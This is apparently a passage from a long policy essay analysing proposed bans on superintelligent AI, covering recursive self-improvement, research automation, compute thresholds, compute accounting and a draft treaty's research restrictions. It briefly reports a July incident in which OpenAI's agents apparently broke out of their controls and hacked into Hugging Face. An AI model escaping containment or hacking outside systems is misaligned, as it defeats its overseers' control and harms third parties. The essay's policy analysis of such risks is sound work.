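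Khanna's proposal would ban self-improvement at first, but an agency could eventually approve it, so the ban could later become regulation. The precursor ban's sponsors describe no comparable end date for it, although they do for their pause on advanced AI. Khanna's bill would make it a crime for employees to disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and for people to *knowingly* deploy an unauthorised system, whereas S. 5493 also punishes recklessness. An engineer can tell whether she has switched off a log far more easily than whether a model could lead to superintelligence.

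Khanna had not yet introduced his bill when Stan described it on 29 September, but he had shared a summary with CNBC. Stan's account of the summary does not define "recursively self-improve". Casar's skinny bill was still a plan in mid-November. Any bill introduced in 2026 would lapse in early January 2027 along with S. 5493, so Khanna and Casar will probably need to start again in the new Congress, and could still define the term.

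Legislators defining self-improving AI would have to decide whether a system that builds its successor has improved itself. Laboratories usually train a new model instead of rewriting the old one, so a defendant could argue that model A built model B and did not improve itself. The word "recursively" adds another difficulty, because a process is recursive only if its output feeds back into it. If A builds B, that happens only when B starts building C. A court that read the word strictly might find no breach until then, when B, a product of automated research, would already be running.

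### From code completion to an AI that trains its successor

The three phrases in these proposals, "automate", "greatly accelerate" and "recursively self-improve", cover different amounts of automation. To see the differences, suppose a laboratory wants to make training cheaper, and a researcher suspects that showing a model its training examples in a better order would help.

With code completion, the researcher types the first line of a program that sorts the examples, and a tool suggests the next ten. With code-writing agents, she describes the program in a paragraph, an agent writes and tests it, and she reviews the result. At the next level, agents run the experiments. They start 40 small training runs with different orderings of the examples, restart the ones that crash, and send her a chart.

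When agents choose the experiments, the researcher asks only for cheaper training. An agent tries ordering, abandons it after five runs, and tests another method that it rates as more promising. Finally, a system could adopt the best method, train a more capable successor, and hand the project over to it without anyone reviewing the decision.

| Level of automation | "Automate" | "Greatly accelerate" | "Recursively self-improve" |
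|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Only if automating any small part is enough | Probably not | No |
| Agents write most code | If automating a large part is enough | Depends on the laboratory | Only in a loose sense |
| Agents run experiments | If automating a large part is enough | Depends on the laboratory | Only in a loose sense |
| Agents choose experiments | Probably | Probably | Arguably |
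| System trains its successor without human review | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes, if building a successor counts |

How broadly "automate" applies depends on whether it means automating part of the research process or all of it. Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the word needs no adverb, so a prosecutor would not have to show that a model automates research *greatly*. That is grammatically right, but the rest of the phrase supports a narrower reading. Almost any system that greatly accelerates research does so by automating part of it, so if partial automation were enough, the words "or greatly accelerate" would add very little. A judge could give those words some effect by reserving "automate" for systems that can carry out the process more or less from start to finish.

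"Greatly accelerate" is harder to place because the effect of a model depends on who uses it. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. If tasks have to follow one another, AI does a share *s* of the original work, and it does that share *a* times as fast, the whole project runs faster by a factor of

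1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*a*).

A model that programs ten times as fast as a person would speed up some laboratories more than others. In a laboratory where programming takes up 80% of a project, the project would run about 3.6 times as fast. In a second laboratory, where programming takes up 30% and researchers spend most of the remaining time waiting for chips, it would run only about 1.4 times as fast. A jury could reasonably find great acceleration in the first laboratory and not in the second. But the bill bans the *capacity* to accelerate research, so the second laboratory might be liable for what its model could do in the first. It would then need to know how its competitors work to tell whether its own model was legal.

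### How far AI research is already automated

By September 2026, leading laboratories were openly saying that AI increasingly builds its own next version. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported two such disclosures in a single week. Evidence from the following two months was more detailed but indicated different levels of automation.

At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code by October, but the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. This matches the level at which agents write most code. A laboratory can therefore automate much of its programming without greatly accelerating its research, presumably because programming was not the main bottleneck.

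The effect appears larger at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, AI accounts for between 0.5 and 1 of the increase. The rate without it would be between 1 and 1.5, so AI makes progress roughly 1.3 to 2 times as fast.

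It is debatable whether that is "great" acceleration, as Reason acknowledges. A factor of 1.3 would save a laboratory about three months in a year's work, which is valuable but hardly alarming. A factor of 2 would save six months and is more plausibly what the sponsors mean. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on vaguer ones may be slower.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about choosing experiments. It gave AI models and 24 experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the models drew the conclusions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, models go from matching the best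 expert attempt to beating it by that margin in under four months, and Congress could easily take longer than that to pass a bill.

The tasks were short and self-contained, so the result doesn't show that AI can direct a laboratory. Some models also did poorly at judging AI safety proposals in the TASTE experiments, which suggests that AI's research judgement is still uneven. Even so, TasteVal could be useful to a prosecutor under S. 5493 because the bill's criterion is capacity, and a laboratory test can demonstrate a capacity even if no company uses it. Khanna's wording refers to models that recursively self-improve, which seems to require that the self-improvement actually happens.

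None of these studies describes a system that trains its successor without human review. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains in an interview published on 29 November. He meant that AI helps to build its successors. Every leading laboratory already practises recursive self-improvement in that loose sense, and if a ban left the term undefined, a prosecutor could quote an executive's words against the company. The company could cite its October report of no significant speed-up in its defence.

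### Should the ban cover systems already in use?

Reason objects that S. 5493 would outlaw AI that companies have already built and sold. The argument relies partly on the sponsors' statement that current models already hack and automate research. One banned trait is enough to make a model illegal, so the ban would apply even if the evidence on research automation were doubtful. Developers could not easily remove the ability to automate research, because an agent needs much the same skills to write and debug AI training code as it does to write and debug a hospital's booking system. Making a model useless for AI training code would probably make it worse at the booking system too.

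The sponsors can accept most of this and reply that such systems are the problem. Their strongest evidence comes from the July incident at OpenAI. According to Narativ, the company's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It would be odd for a law written in response to that incident to exempt the kind of system that caused it. In their September press release, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors also argued that laboratories had promised to stop if safety fell behind and then had not stopped. Casar told Roll Call that leaving safety to companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

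This is a good argument for restricting systems that have broken out of their controls, but a weaker one for banning everything on the list. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence about hacking and containment, but much weaker evidence about a model that speeds up research under close supervision. The ban's breadth would also create a practical problem as soon as it took effect. Because possession is an offence, a company could not comply just by switching a model off. It would have to delete the model or remove the trait, and so would a hospital or university with its own copy. Casar's hope for medical breakthroughs is hard to reconcile with this unless the law allowed time to comply or exempted particular uses.

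A ban limited to self-improvement would avoid much of this disruption, since customers could keep the models they have and laboratories could keep using them for ordinary programming. But human researchers could still build a superintelligence, though probably more slowly, and a model that hacks into computers would be legal as long as it didn't improve itself. Khanna's wider bill partly addresses the risk from hacking models with licensing and controls to stop models escaping. The choice between the two bans depends largely on whether automated research is the main route to superintelligence. If it is, the narrow ban would provide most of the benefit with much less disruption.

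The worry about foreign rivals is more serious for this ban than for most. If self-improvement compounds, a country that allows it could pull further ahead every month, and a little extra effort would not be enough for a country that forbids it to catch up. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. Khanna's bill asks the administration to seek enforceable agreements and use targeted export controls to deter China and others. Compounding also gives a rival government a reason to want limits, because it too could lose control of the result. But an agreement would have to cover work done on a company's own computers, where an outsider may see nothing unusual.

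### Does "could lead to" have a stopping point?

The ban's scope depends on whether the six listed traits are the whole definition or only examples. If the list is complete, a new trait becomes illegal only when Congress adds it. If the traits are examples, the test is whether a characteristic "could lead to" superintelligence, a phrase that by itself sets almost no limit. Coding ability, a good memory, skill at mathematics and the ability to read research papers could all lead to superintelligence. The word "characteristic" does exclude things that are not traits of an AI system, such as computer chips and human researchers.

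The main difficulty is the word "could", which leaves open how likely the outcome has to be and how many further discoveries it may require. A trait with a one in a million chance of leading to superintelligence could still lead to it. Changing "could" to "is likely to" would help, but experts disagree so widely about the route to superintelligence that each side at a trial could find an expert to support its case.

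A court might interpret the phrase narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used a law against chemical weapons to charge a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the property of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor thumb burn. The statute's definition covered almost any harmful chemical, but the Supreme Court refused to read it that broadly, partly because ordinary assaults are normally a matter for the states. A judge could similarly refuse to treat a spelling checker as a precursor to superintelligence. Such a ruling would do little to protect the developer of a leading AI model, whose work is close to what the sponsors had in mind.

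The law of attempted crimes offers a more useful limit. Laying a fire in somebody's house may be attempted arson, though buying matches is not. In *Commonwealth v. Peaslee* (1901), a Massachusetts arson case, Oliver Wendell Holmes treated the line between preparation and attempt as a question of degree that depends largely on how near the defendant came to the crime. A precursor law could also use nearness, for example by covering a trait only if it would let a system reach superintelligence without further discoveries by human researchers.

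That test would allow code completion but ban a system that could keep training better successors until it reached superintelligence. It would probably also allow agents that choose good experiments but depend on people for new methods. The test would still require a forecast, and TasteVal suggests that the forecast could go out of date within months. An agency could review the list of covered systems, perhaps every quarter, and give developers notice before adding one, so that nobody became a criminal because a model turned out to be closer to superintelligence than experts had thought.

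## Drawing the line by computing power

A court can apply a limit on training compute without deciding what a system can do or where its abilities might lead. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. Training compute is only a proxy for danger, and a poor proxy does far more harm in a ban than in the reporting laws that use compute thresholds today.

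### Calculating training compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (another name for the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that the model processes during training. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

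6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Developers can also calculate computing use from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' top speed and the fraction of that speed they reach. A thousand Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, perform about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP if they run for 30 days at half their top speed. The owner of a data centre could do this calculation without seeing the model.

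In the formula, N should include only the parameters a model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if N is 37 billion and 6 × 10^25 if N is 671 billion. The first figure is right, because unused parameters add no computation. The second would wrongly put the model above the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

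Lawmakers like training compute mainly because developers largely know it in advance. Under a capability ban, a company may discover only after training that it has made something illegal, whereas a developer has to book chips before using 10^25 FLOP. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that compute is easy to calculate and that outsiders can check it without learning trade secrets. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold exempts small companies.

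Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it.

### Triggers for scrutiny and triggers for a ban

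The main thresholds look alike on paper but have very different consequences.

| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in January 2025) | 10^26 | Reports to the government on training plans, safety tests and the security of the weights |
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 | Extra duties: notification, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
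| California's SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 | Transparency duties, such as publishing safety information |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 (proposed) | 10^25 | A temporary pause, then a charter requirement |
| Draft treaty (proposed) | 10^22 | Advance reporting, approval by inspectors and monitoring |
| Draft treaty (proposed) | 10^23 | A ban on further training of an existing model |
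| Draft treaty (proposed) | 10^24 | A ban on the training run |

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that turns out to be mediocre. EU law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk" because it used more than 10^25 FLOP, but the company can submit evidence that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The duties for systemic-risk models apply while the Commission considers the evidence, and end if it agrees. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that used less than 10^25 FLOP. It can therefore correct mistakes in either direction, with some paperwork and delay.

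If 10^25 were a criminal limit, the same company would have committed a crime by training a mediocre model, while a competitor that built something dangerous with 9 × 10^24 would not. The draft treaty's technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, which would cover some of the harmless cases, but a developer would need permission beforehand. Under the treaty, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to create superintelligence, and there is no procedure like the EU's for showing afterwards that the model is harmless.

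Because the errors are so serious, the level at which a ban applies matters a great deal, but drafters disagree widely about it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify an amount of training compute to prohibit. One sets the threshold at 10^24, another at 10^25 and the other two at 10^27, a thousand times the lowest figure. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because they expect models below it to be safe with current methods and wanted a buffer in case methods improve. They concede that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities.

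Even the highest of these limits may not be far above the computing power developers use now. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, a developer who used 10^26 FLOP in April 2025 would reach 10^27 by about September 2026.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

A threshold that stays the same permits more capable models every year, because researchers find ways to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a training run at threshold L can match a model that would have needed

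L × *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

at the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts *g* at roughly 2 to 6, based on a study from 2024. For the draft treaty's ban at 10^24, three years of progress would have the following effect.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over three years | Compute needed today for the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 times | 27 times | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
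| 6 times | 216 times | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP |

In the middle case, a model trained legally three years from now could do what today takes more than twice the computing power set by the EU threshold. To keep legal models from becoming more capable, the treaty's members would have to lower the ban's threshold to about 3.7 × 10^22 operations by then.

These estimates are very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates yearly gains of four and five times for two generations of Meta's Llama models, but its 95% intervals together run from 1 to 10. Over three years, that range runs from no drift to a thousandfold drift. The rate may also depend on model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with its own finding that the gain could be only 20-fold for tiny models trained with about 10^16 FLOP.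 Over three years, the first rate gives a gain of about 20-fold and the second about 2.5-fold. The treaty's ban is much closer to the scale of today's leading models than to 10^16 FLOP, so the faster rate is probably the better guide. However, some of the techniques behind that rate may be less useful to developers who can never train above 10^24 FLOP.

To deal with drift, the draft treaty restricts research into better algorithms and lets its technical body change the thresholds. In urgent cases, the body's director could lower a threshold immediately for 30 days. Extending the change would require approval from an executive council, whose initial members are the United States and China. A national criminal law would need to give more notice. A company might plan a training run for months and find halfway through that it had become a crime, unless the law applied the threshold in force on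 the day training began.

In the EU, by contrast, France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to one, although tens more models were about to cross the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

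Raising a threshold for scrutiny makes sense when regulators have examined many models of a given size and found little wrong with them, because their time is better spent on newer models. But a capability dangerous enough to ban doesn't become less dangerous when methods that need less computing power let more people develop it. A ban's threshold should therefore usually fall over time, unless experience shows that models near it are safe or society becomes better protected against them.

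### How many models each threshold would catch

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed the two most common thresholds. They projected that the total computing power available for AI will grow about fourfold a year, and allocated a share of it to training. They then divided that share among large and small models, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

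In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. Kumar and Manning expect about 165 models above 10^25 (90% interval: 103 to 306) and about 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148) by the end of 2028. These are worldwide totals, so some may never reach the European market, but the data cover only notable models, which probably makes the forecast too low. The draft treaty's ban on training would have covered more models from the start, since Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 above 10^24 by mid-2025.

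If a law requires models to be scrutinized, the forecast mainly matters for staffing, because an office that can examine 30 models properly may not manage 165. If the law bans them, the forecast is a rough estimate of how many models the world would go without, along with any useful work they would have done.

A relative threshold would keep the number of models covered steadier. A law covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecasts. This could suit a regulator with a fixed budget, but it can't work for long as a ban. If nobody may train a model within a factor of ten of the largest, the largest never changes and the threshold becomes fixed.

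### What counts towards the total

Laws that use a compute threshold need accounting rules, because developers do much more than a single training run. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles meant to make the count hard to game:

1. Count all the computing and money a developer spends on a project.
2. Leave out existing resources that anyone can get for free.
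3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates.
5. Require itemised reports that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute.
7. Update the rules and thresholds regularly.

The Commission's guidelines are narrower in several places.

| Use of computing | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the original developer | Counts | Counts |
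| Generating private training data | Counts, including discarded samples | Counts |
| Training a teacher model | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Training a reward model | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Failed experiments | Mostly don't count | Count if they belong to the project |
| Safety testing | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if it adds no capability |
| Answering users after release | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

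Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples after the main training run, called pre-training. Heim and Koessler would leave it out of the computing total because it usually adds only about 1% and customers may repeat it many times. That was reasonable in 2024, but fine-tuning now uses more computing. One form, reasoning training, rewards a model for solving problems step by step. In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI reported that the computing used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and might soon exceed the amount used for pre-training. A ban that didn't count it would not cover a large part of how developers now make models more capable.

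It is harder to decide whether to count the teacher model in distillation, where a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". This takes far less computation than training a model to the same level without a teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a company owns a teacher that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP before a ban at 10^24 took effect, and trains a student with 9 × 10^23. The student is legal by the Commission's method, but it is far over the limit if the teacher's computation counts. Casper and colleagues want to count teachers because developers could otherwise move most of a project's computing into the part that is exempt. The draft treaty counts only the student's run, but it would allow a run of that size only with techniques on an approved list, so the treaty's technical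 body could block distillation by leaving it off the list.

Reward models raise a similar question because the Commission's list leaves out the computing used to train them. They score a model's answers during reasoning training, and a better reward model usually produces a better model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers gave their reward model much of the credit for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

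Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written, can also take a lot of computing. For Microsoft's phi-4 model, it took about a quarter as much as pre-training. The Commission counts every sample generated, so a developer who generates 100 and keeps the best ten must count all 100. But it leaves out publicly accessible data, and on a literal reading a developer could lower its total by publishing its own data. Casper and colleagues anticipate this and suggest that anything a developer released in the six months or so before a project began should still count towards that project.

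Whether discarded training runs count toward a compute limit could decide a criminal case. A developer might train ten versions of a model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP each and keep the best. If every version counts, the total is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the treaty's limit for a single run, but if only the best one counts, the developer is well under it. Casper and colleagues would include discarded branches, but they report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving them out. The Commission's guidelines could support either answer. The discarded versions might count under the rule on discarded samples, because choosing the best of ten is arguably part of making the product, or they might be exempt as experiments that only teach the staff something.

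None of the laws that *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews attaches a duty to inference, the computing done when somebody uses the model. This leaves a large gap because, according to *Beyond Training*, a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts may need only 10^24 FLOP of training to reach a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP in a model that answers in one pass. Training with 10^24 FLOP would not exceed the draft treaty's limit.

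This gap is hard to close by adding inference to the total. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, a third of what it takes to train on one. If DeepSeek-V3 wrote a billion tokens while working on one difficult problem, it would use about 7.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly 1/44,000 of its training compute. Counting all customers' use would raise the total a great deal, but the result would mostly measure popularity. EU researchers have proposed popularity as a separate measure, based on monthly user numbers, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. That measure is sensible for harms that spread through wide use, but it is a poor proxy for superintelligence, because the most dangerous model might have no users outside the laboratory that built it.

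Even with a perfect list of what to count, estimates of computing power will contain some error. The Commission accepts an estimate if the true figure is within 30% of it. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^23 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^24. An error of that size is harmless in a reporting law, but under a ban at 10^24 it could be the difference between a legal project and a crime. A criminal statute could allow for such errors by accepting a careful, documented estimate as a defence.

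### When a modified model counts as new

Under the Commission's guideline, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission confirms the figure and says it expects such cases to be exceptional. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original total uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The one-third test doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later training all counts as work on the same model.

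The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of extra data takes more computing if the model is larger. But a modification that uses well under a third of the original computing can still change a model profoundly. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by giving the base version of DeepSeek-V3 reasoning training, which raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. According to Epoch AI, this used only about a fifth as much computing as the pre-training, so another company could have done the same work without reaching the one-third threshold. Three companies could also modify a model in turn, each adding 30% to the computing used for the version it received, and more than double the total without any of them reaching the threshold.

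The one-third rule is tolerable in the EU because it mainly decides who must do the paperwork, and the developer of a powerful original model already has duties. It would be a bad rule for a ban, because it allows the most additional training for the largest models. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP could receive up to 10^26 more, a hundred times the amount at which the draft treaty would ban a new training run. Scher and colleagues instead set a fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. This would have prohibited R1-Zero, whose reasoning training took roughly 6.6 × 10^23. They accept that nobody can stop people using powerful models that are already free to download, but think governments could prevent large modifications to them.

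### Is compute a good enough proxy?

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter. More compute fairly reliably lowers a model's error on its training task, and lower error tends to bring more capability, so a compute threshold is an easy way to pick out the models that deserve a proper examination. They also consider the threshold hard to evade, since a developer who cuts compute usually gets a weaker model. But they argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must finally adopt. They would accept precautions triggered by compute if regulators could lift any that proved unnecessary. The pause in S. 5493 arguably meets that condition because a company could later get a charter, whereas a permanent ban at a fixed compute threshold does not.

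The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker questioned in 2024 whether training compute tracks risk well, and warned that thresholds could soon be obsolete, according to Heim and Koessler. They reply that the link between compute and capability weakens gradually, which gives regulators time to update the threshold, and that Hooker overlooked how limited a role thresholds play in existing laws. The second point is convincing for those laws, but not for a ban, where the threshold alone determines what is prohibited.

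Epoch AI's more specific objection is that total training compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. When the EU drafted its Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so the total was a reasonable guide. Operations now differ much more in how much capability they add. OpenAI's o1 model scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, its probable base, and the additional reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the base model's compute. Using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have changed the score very little. Tools such as a web browser or a coding environment can add more capability without any training. If that is right, regularly updating a threshold won't be enough, because models with the same total can differ greatly in capability. Epoch AI still doesn't recommend abandoning compute as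 a measure, because developers still allocate most of it in advance, auditors can check it afterwards, and the most advanced capabilities will probably continue to come from the projects that use the most.

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that a fixed threshold catches more small companies as computing gets cheaper, but raising it to spare them would miss models that have become more efficient. He points out that 18 months after the release of GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, models with 8 billion matched it on key tests. By the formula, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below even the draft treaty's threshold for a ban. Ball also expects developers to spread training over several data centres, which wouldn't change the total computation but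 could make it harder to detect.

Ball's concern for small companies is weaker against a ban, because a dangerous training run is no safer when a start-up does it. Drift is a much more serious problem for a ban. The Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below its threshold, but a ban that relies on compute alone would not cover such a model. Over-inclusion is also worse under a ban. The Commission would not treat a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP as general-purpose AI, and so would not apply these duties to it. Under the draft treaty, a slightly larger weather model would be illegal without an exemption.

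A ban also gives developers a stronger reason to stay under the threshold than a reporting law does. Avoiding a reporting law saves them at most some paperwork and scrutiny, so few would redesign a model for it. Under a ban, they might have no product unless they got more capability from each operation, so they would put their best engineers on distillation, reasoning training and longer inference. Heim and Koessler observe that less compute means a weaker model, but this holds for a given design and training method, both of which the engineers would change. Existing laws provide little evidence of how large this effect would be, because their penalties are mild by comparison and they rely on figures that developers report themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that no regulator has an independent technical means of checking those figures.

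## Banning research itself

A limit on training compute gives engineers a reason to get more capability out of each operation, and much of the research on how to do so takes very little compute. Scher and colleagues therefore added restrictions on research to the compute limits in their draft treaty. They call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but think these are necessary. The restrictions apply to papers and lectures as well as experiments, so they are harder to define than a compute threshold and, in the United States, much harder to defend in court.

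### Why a compute limit may not be enough

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 to illustrate how much computing power better algorithms can replace. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million hours of chip time to train it, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1-405B, which performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but even triple that figure would be just over a quarter of Meta's total.

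Scher and colleagues worry about steady progress as well as sudden jumps. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, inspectors who wanted the same assurance would have to monitor pairs of chips after two years, single chips after three, and eventually home computers. A jump could be worse because it would come with little warning. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need hardly any specialised chips.

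Most of this research is cheap by the standards of the industry. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the computation in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if no researcher could use more than eight H100s, which together cost around $250,000 in 2025. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/250 of the amount at which the draft treaty would require even a report.

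Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, acknowledges that published papers leave out failed experiments, and that closed laboratories may do more expensive research than he could see. The compute behind new innovations has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median for those that need substantial computation will reach the treaty's limit for a single training run, 10^24 FLOP, in 2028. Scher (2026) adds in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large models. A compute limit would therefore make it harder to find out which ideas matter, but researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow progress in algorithms dramatically, and his evidence supports that for the kind of research that produced the models of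 2024.

### The draft treaty as a whole

The draft treaty, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, would commit every member state to preventing the development of superintelligence within its borders. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities, and would generally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. If a country tried to build a superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack its data centres.

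The halt could last for decades. The drafters suggest several conditions for ending it, including many years of success in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty and describe stages that would begin with transparency measures.

### What Article VIII restricts

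Article VIII of the draft restricts "only research that would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or that would undermine the checks on compliance. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capability towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- methods of spreading training over many sites that would allow superintelligence to emerge outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute limits
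- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The two entries on chips set no minimum size for an improvement. Read alone, they cover a design that cuts a chip's electricity use by 1%, although a court could use the opening words about material advance to exclude it. Chip research is on the list partly because efficient chips draw less power, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide.

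For training methods, the scope of the ban depends largely on the words "significantly" and "dramatically", which the treaty does not define. The drafters make the scope less certain by arguing in their commentary that the ban must cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", which is much wider than research that *would materially* advance towards superintelligence. An official who followed the commentary could restrict an ordinary engineering paper that the article's own words would not cover.

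The treaty allows and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities. The article words this condition in two ways. One version exempts applied work unless it advances those abilities "toward ASI levels", while the other exempts it only if it does not advance them at all. Research that made a model slightly better at reasoning might meet the first version but not the second.

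The Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Prohibited research would be banned. The article gives the division no criterion for choosing between the classes, although the choice could determine whether researchers face monitoring or prison. The treaty leaves penalties to each country, and Scher considers prison sentences plausible.

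The treaty also bars governments from assisting or sharing prohibited research, whether by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The list is long because projects can span borders. A company in one country could employ a programmer in another who operates chips in a third, and all three governments would be responsible under the treaty. Teaching is the most awkward item. A lecturer could presumably still explain the transformer, since the article targets improvements rather than existing knowledge, but she might not be allowed to explain a prohibited method even after thousands of people had read about it online.

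Researchers, companies and governments could ask the division whether a project is restricted, which is an advantage over a statute that leaves people to guess. The division could also change the boundaries, and the treaty allows the same 30-day emergency changes to them as to the compute thresholds. American agencies normally take much longer. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), White House review of a significant rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and a final review 90 more. Congress could exempt research rules from these steps, but researchers would then get less warning of a change.

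### Four hard cases

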